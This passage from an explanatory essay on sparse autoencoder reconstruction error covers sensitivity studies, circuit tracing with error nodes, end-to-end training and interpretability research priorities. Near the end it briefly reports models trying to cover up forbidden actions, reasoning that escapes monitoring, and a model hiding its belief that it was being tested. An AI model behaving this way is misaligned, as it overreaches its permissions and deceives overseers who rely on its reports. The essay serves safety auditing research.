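where the matrix $H$ contains the sensitivity of the predictions to changes in each direction. The reconstruction loss is the average of $e^\top e$, which weights all directions equally. A random error has average sensitivity. In terms of this approximation, Gurnee found that SAE errors lie in directions that are 2.2 to 4.5 times as sensitive as average.

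### Why errors of equal size do unequal harm

One of Gurnee's explanations is that the random changes were unusually harmless. If activations varied in only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the other 500 had little effect on the model's output, a random change would put half of its squared length into those other 500, while an SAE's error would stay mostly within the 500 that matter. The SAE's error would have about twice the effect of the random change. To explain the whole range from 2.2 to 4.5, between about 55% and 78% of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would need to have little effect on its output.

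Another cause Gurnee suspected is features that are active very often. GPT-2 represents a token's position in the text in about 20 dimensions, so position alone may need 20 active latents. Nested features can also require many latents, since a passage about Central Park may also activate features for New York City, New York State and the United States. A sparse code can't include every active feature, and representing all of them roughly may help the model's predictions more than representing a few accurately.

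A reply in the comments on Gurnee's post calls the result tentative evidence that SAEs are working. On this view, later layers read an activation through its dot products with particular directions. Because features in superposition overlap slightly, the model needs some way to ignore small dot products, such as a threshold. A random change of length 1 in 768 dimensions typically shifts the dot product with any given direction by only 0.036, so it may fall below every threshold. If an SAE has the right directions but gets the strengths of 60 features slightly wrong, an error of the same length would shift each of their dot products by about 0.13, which may be enough to alter what the model computes.

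The commenter was unsure how far this applies when the SAE's learned directions are also imperfect. Gurnee found the argument sensible but thought the real explanation was more complicated. If the argument fully explained the result, nearly every reconstruction should be more harmful than the random changes, but many were not.

If the reply is correct, a dictionary can be right while its reconstructions are unusually harmful. That would reassure those in the dispute about zero loss who want to find the true features, but it would make a small remaining error a more serious problem for those who want a drop-in replacement.

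#### A fairer comparison

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic random changes. They changed each activation in the direction of the difference between two random vectors generated with the same mean and covariance as real activations. An earlier attempt at a realistic baseline had moved each activation towards another one, which also subtracts part of the original activation. They found that this subtraction is especially harmful, so the earlier baseline was unfair too.

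With the new baseline, the SAE errors no longer looked unusual on average. At layer 6, the reconstructions and the random changes caused nearly the same KL divergence. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

Much of the gap Gurnee found therefore came from comparing SAE errors with changes in directions the model rarely uses. An SAE error can still do a lot of harm, about as much as an equally large change in a direction in which activations commonly vary.

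Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along the directions of single latents that were inactive in the passage. These steps always changed the predictions more than steps in uniformly random directions. Compared with the realistic baseline, they changed the predictions more for some SAEs and less for others, depending on the SAE's type and L0. The theory in the comments would suggest that a step along one true feature changes the predictions more than a step spread over many, so these results give it mixed support at best.

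*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested reconstructions by moving one activation gradually towards another and recording the step at which the model's output changed fastest. On average, this was step 41.1 when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was the SAE's reconstruction of a real activation, and 52.5 when it was random. By this measure, reconstructions mostly behave like real activations, with a small systematic shift that suggests some information was lost. But the test moves activations a long way, so it can miss the small errors that matter when a reconstruction replaces the original.

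### What the error does inside a model

If the error were only noise, removing it should not disrupt any particular task. Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, tested this on Gemma-2 2B with a subject-verb agreement task. Given "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to continue with "go" rather than "goes", which requires keeping track of the subject, "girls".

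Kutsyk and colleagues used a method that rewrites each activation exactly, as the sum of its SAE features and the remaining error. Researchers can then remove any feature or error separately and see how the model's answer changes. They removed each one by replacing it with its average value over the data set. They scored the result by its faithfulness, which is 1 if the model favors the correct verb as strongly as usual and 0 if it does no better than when everything is replaced by its average.

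Removing nearly all the residual-stream errors at the last token reduced faithfulness to 0.13, even though every SAE feature could still be active. This is close to complete failure on a very common English pattern. The errors in layers 11 to 18 seemed to matter most, since removing only those reduced faithfulness to about 0.3.

Kutsyk and colleagues then kept the errors out but reset about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their values from a normal run. This brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors in earlier layers therefore seem to contain information that the model uses to compute these features, even though the SAEs in those layers don't represent it.

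Their preferred explanation is that the model builds up some features over several layers. The partial results would be useful to the model, but an SAE trained on a single layer wouldn't capture them as features, so they would end up in its error. They tried to test this with dictionaries shared between layers, but training went badly. Other possible explanations include ordinary features that a dozen SAEs in a row failed to learn and mechanisms left over from early in the model's training.

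Removing the errors might also make the activations so abnormal that later layers malfunction, even if the errors contain no information about grammar. This can't be the whole explanation, because inserting the errors from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject pushes the model towards the other verb form, but it could be part of it. Engels and colleagues split the error into linear and nonlinear parts. Removing each part separately would help to decide between the explanations, since the linear part probably contains more of the unlearned features.

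The study covers one task in one model, and Kutsyk and colleagues call their results preliminary. They also found that the usual faithfulness score for such explanations becomes extreme when the model only weakly prefers one verb, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. When they kept only the third of the examples on which the model was confident, the average score of a circuit with about 1,000 features and errors fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these examples and failed almost completely on the rest.

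An SAE can represent the result of a computation but miss the steps leading to it. In a normal run, the SAE's code at layer 18 contains features for a plural subject, but a reader could not use the SAEs to explain where those features came from, because part of the explanation is in the reconstruction errors.

### Uses that don't need a faithful replacement

In another comment on Gurnee's post, a reader questioned the goal of zero loss. The reader noted that SAEs in toy experiments can recover the data's true features while some loss remains, and that noise raises the loss further. Researchers might therefore use the learned directions without plugging the SAE into the model, in which case good reconstructions wouldn't matter.

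Steering is a clear case. To make a model behave as if some concept were present, a researcher can raise one latent's value by $\Delta$ and leave the SAE's error in place. With $\hat{x}$ as the reconstruction and $d_i$ as the latent's direction, the new activation is

$$(\hat{x} + \Delta d_i) + (x - \hat{x}) = x + \Delta d_i.$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so its error has no effect on the model. What matters is whether $d_i$ points in the right direction.

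Monitoring for a single concept is similar, because it requires only that the right latent fires at the right times. An SAE could do this well even if it missed most of the activation. But the SAE may not be necessary. Kutsyk and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect labelled properties of a text. With a good training method, probes on the full activation did best, so someone who has labels for a concept can avoid the SAE's reconstruction error by using a probe instead.

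The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows in advance what to look for, but omissions also matter more in that setting. A latent that fires can be evidence that a concept is present, but if no worrying latent fires, the dictionary may lack a latent for the worrying concept. Average loss on ordinary text is also weak evidence of how well an SAE handles unusual inputs. SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small's activations from 128-token passages reconstruct activations much less accurately at positions beyond that length, even in the same kind of text.

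Some of the change in a model's predictions may also not be worth explaining. A commenter on Gurnee's post suggested that a substitution loses interesting behavior if it lowers the probability of the correct token, but is less concerning if it only rearranges probabilities among other tokens. The commenter was unsure about this, because researchers may also want to explain why a model is confidently wrong.

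This is a reasonable objection to requiring a KL divergence of exactly zero, but it is weaker against Bushnaq's estimate, which depends on how well the model predicts real text. Information that helps the model predict the next word is not noise in the ordinary sense, though some of it may consist of many small facts that no one needs to understand individually.

### Training on the model's output

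If the goal is to preserve the model's predictions, an SAE can be trained to do that directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the SAE's output into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting probabilities with the original ones using KL divergence. The training loss is this divergence plus the usual L1 penalty on the code, with no squared-error term. The language model's weights stay fixed.

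The reason for training SAEs end to end is that an ordinary SAE may use its limited capacity on features that are large but unimportant to the model. On GPT-2 Small, end-to-end SAEs caused less than 45% of the increase in next-token loss that ordinary SAEs with the same L0 caused. Giving the ordinary SAEs larger dictionaries or twice as much data did not noticeably close the gap. End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long as ordinary training.

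However, the purely end-to-end SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse, both where they were inserted and at every later layer. The model was reaching similar predictions from quite different internal states. Braun and colleagues worried that it might be using a different computation, perhaps one involving part of a later layer that the original activations never use. An explanation based on such an SAE could then describe a computation that the model does not normally perform.

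They therefore trained a third kind of SAE, whose loss also penalises squared error at all the later layers, though not at the layer where the SAE is inserted. The table compares one SAE of each kind, chosen to have similar effects on the predictions. All of them take the residual stream at layer 6 as input.

| Training target | Active latents | Latents in use | Increase in next-token loss | Squared error in later layers |
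|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 | Low |
| The predictions | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 | Much higher |
| The predictions and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 | Close to the first row |

The SAE in the last row does slightly better on predictions than the ordinary one with about half as many active latents, even though it reconstructs the activation at its own layer less accurately. So some of what ordinary SAEs reconstruct must matter little to later layers. A drop-in replacement doesn't need zero squared error at the layer it replaces, as long as its effects on later layers are right.

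It is less clear that end-to-end training finds better features. Braun and colleagues report that the purely end-to-end features were not robust to a change of random starting point. Lee and Heimersheim expected end-to-end features to affect GPT-2's output more strongly than ordinary features, but found that they did not. They also moved the activation further in the direction of each SAE's error. End-to-end SAEs make large errors in directions where the model tolerates them, so its predictions changed little at first, but they changed sharply beyond a distance of about 50, which is somewhat more than half the typical distance between two activations.

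### Carrying the error as a separate term

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, accounts for the error instead of trying to remove it. It uses a relative of the SAE, the transcoder. An SAE reproduces its own input, whereas a transcoder uses a sparse code to predict the output of one of the model's blocks of neurons (an MLP) from that block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the predicted outputs of the MLP at its own layer and of all later MLPs.

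Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from an interpretability company, describes two ways to use one. A full replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP's output, so the errors accumulate. A local replacement model handles one prompt at a time. It records the difference between each MLP's true output and the prediction, and adds it back:

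$$y = \hat{y} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = y - \hat{y}.$$

Goodfire's best transcoder for GPT-2 Small had 79 active features on average and a token accuracy of 59%. Token accuracy is presumably the share of tokens for which GPT-2 predicts the same next token after the transcoder is substituted at every layer. Small errors at each layer could produce accuracy this low. If each of the 12 layers independently changed 4.3% of the predictions, agreement would fall to 59%.

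The local replacement model matches GPT-2 exactly on a given prompt because it adds back the transcoders' recorded errors. Researchers can then draw a graph of how features influence one another and the answer on that prompt, with the errors as extra nodes. However, the exact match isn't evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that always predicted zero would match too, because its errors would contain the entire output it was supposed to predict.

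The graph therefore explains only the influence that passes through features. An error node affects later nodes, but the graph doesn't show what it represents or how the model computed it, so any path traced back to one stops there. If a tenth of the influence at every step comes from error nodes, features account for only 59% of the influence on the answer after five steps back. If a fifth comes from error nodes, features account for only 11% after ten steps.

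The error terms also limit predictions about what the model would do in other circumstances. The local model keeps the recorded errors fixed, but in the real model, changing a feature may change how later MLPs respond and therefore change the errors. The graph can't show this, so circuit tracing relies on experiments on the original model to check such predictions. Kutsyk and colleagues observe that error nodes often carry a substantial share of the influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts, where an explanation may be most valuable.

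GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier work had found neurons that promote years greater than the one in the prompt. Goodfire tested a transcoder on this task and found several features that respond to large numbers and promote larger years. But the most influential of them promoted much the same years whatever the starting year was, including 62 after a starting year of 90. The features are clearly relevant, but no single one captures the comparison that the model performs.

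### Reading the neurons directly

All these methods produce readable descriptions of an activation that leave something out. The model's own neurons leave nothing out, but researchers turned to SAEs because most neurons seemed uninterpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an informal essay from Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that this was largely a mistake. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately.

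If that holds up, readability and accuracy conflict much less. Neuron activations may even be fairly sparse. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the forum writer testingthewaters, Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model and raised its loss by only 2.9%. This is also a substitution test, with the strongest neuron activations as the code. Still, 8% of a large model's neurons is a lot to read, and the percentage can't be compared with SAE results without converting both into something like equivalent compute.

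In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So researchers can do some safety work without a trained dictionary, and therefore without a reconstruction loss.

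### From complete explanations to nearer-term uses

The strongest reason to want a faithful replacement is to explain everything a model does, and two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from that aim. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly, with experiments to measure progress.

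Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to fully understand models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Another reason is the need to investigate real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

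These priorities make zero loss less necessary in practice, but the argument for it remains unanswered. An investigator who wants to know why a model took one action may need only a few correct features and an experiment to confirm them. But claims that a model has no hidden goal, or that a graph shows every cause of an answer, still depend on what the reconstruction error contains.

Reconstruction remains useful as a training signal in the newer work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the descriptions became more informative as training progressed. Anthropic used them in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release,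 where they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The auditors checked their findings with other methods rather than relying on the reconstruction to show that the descriptions were true.
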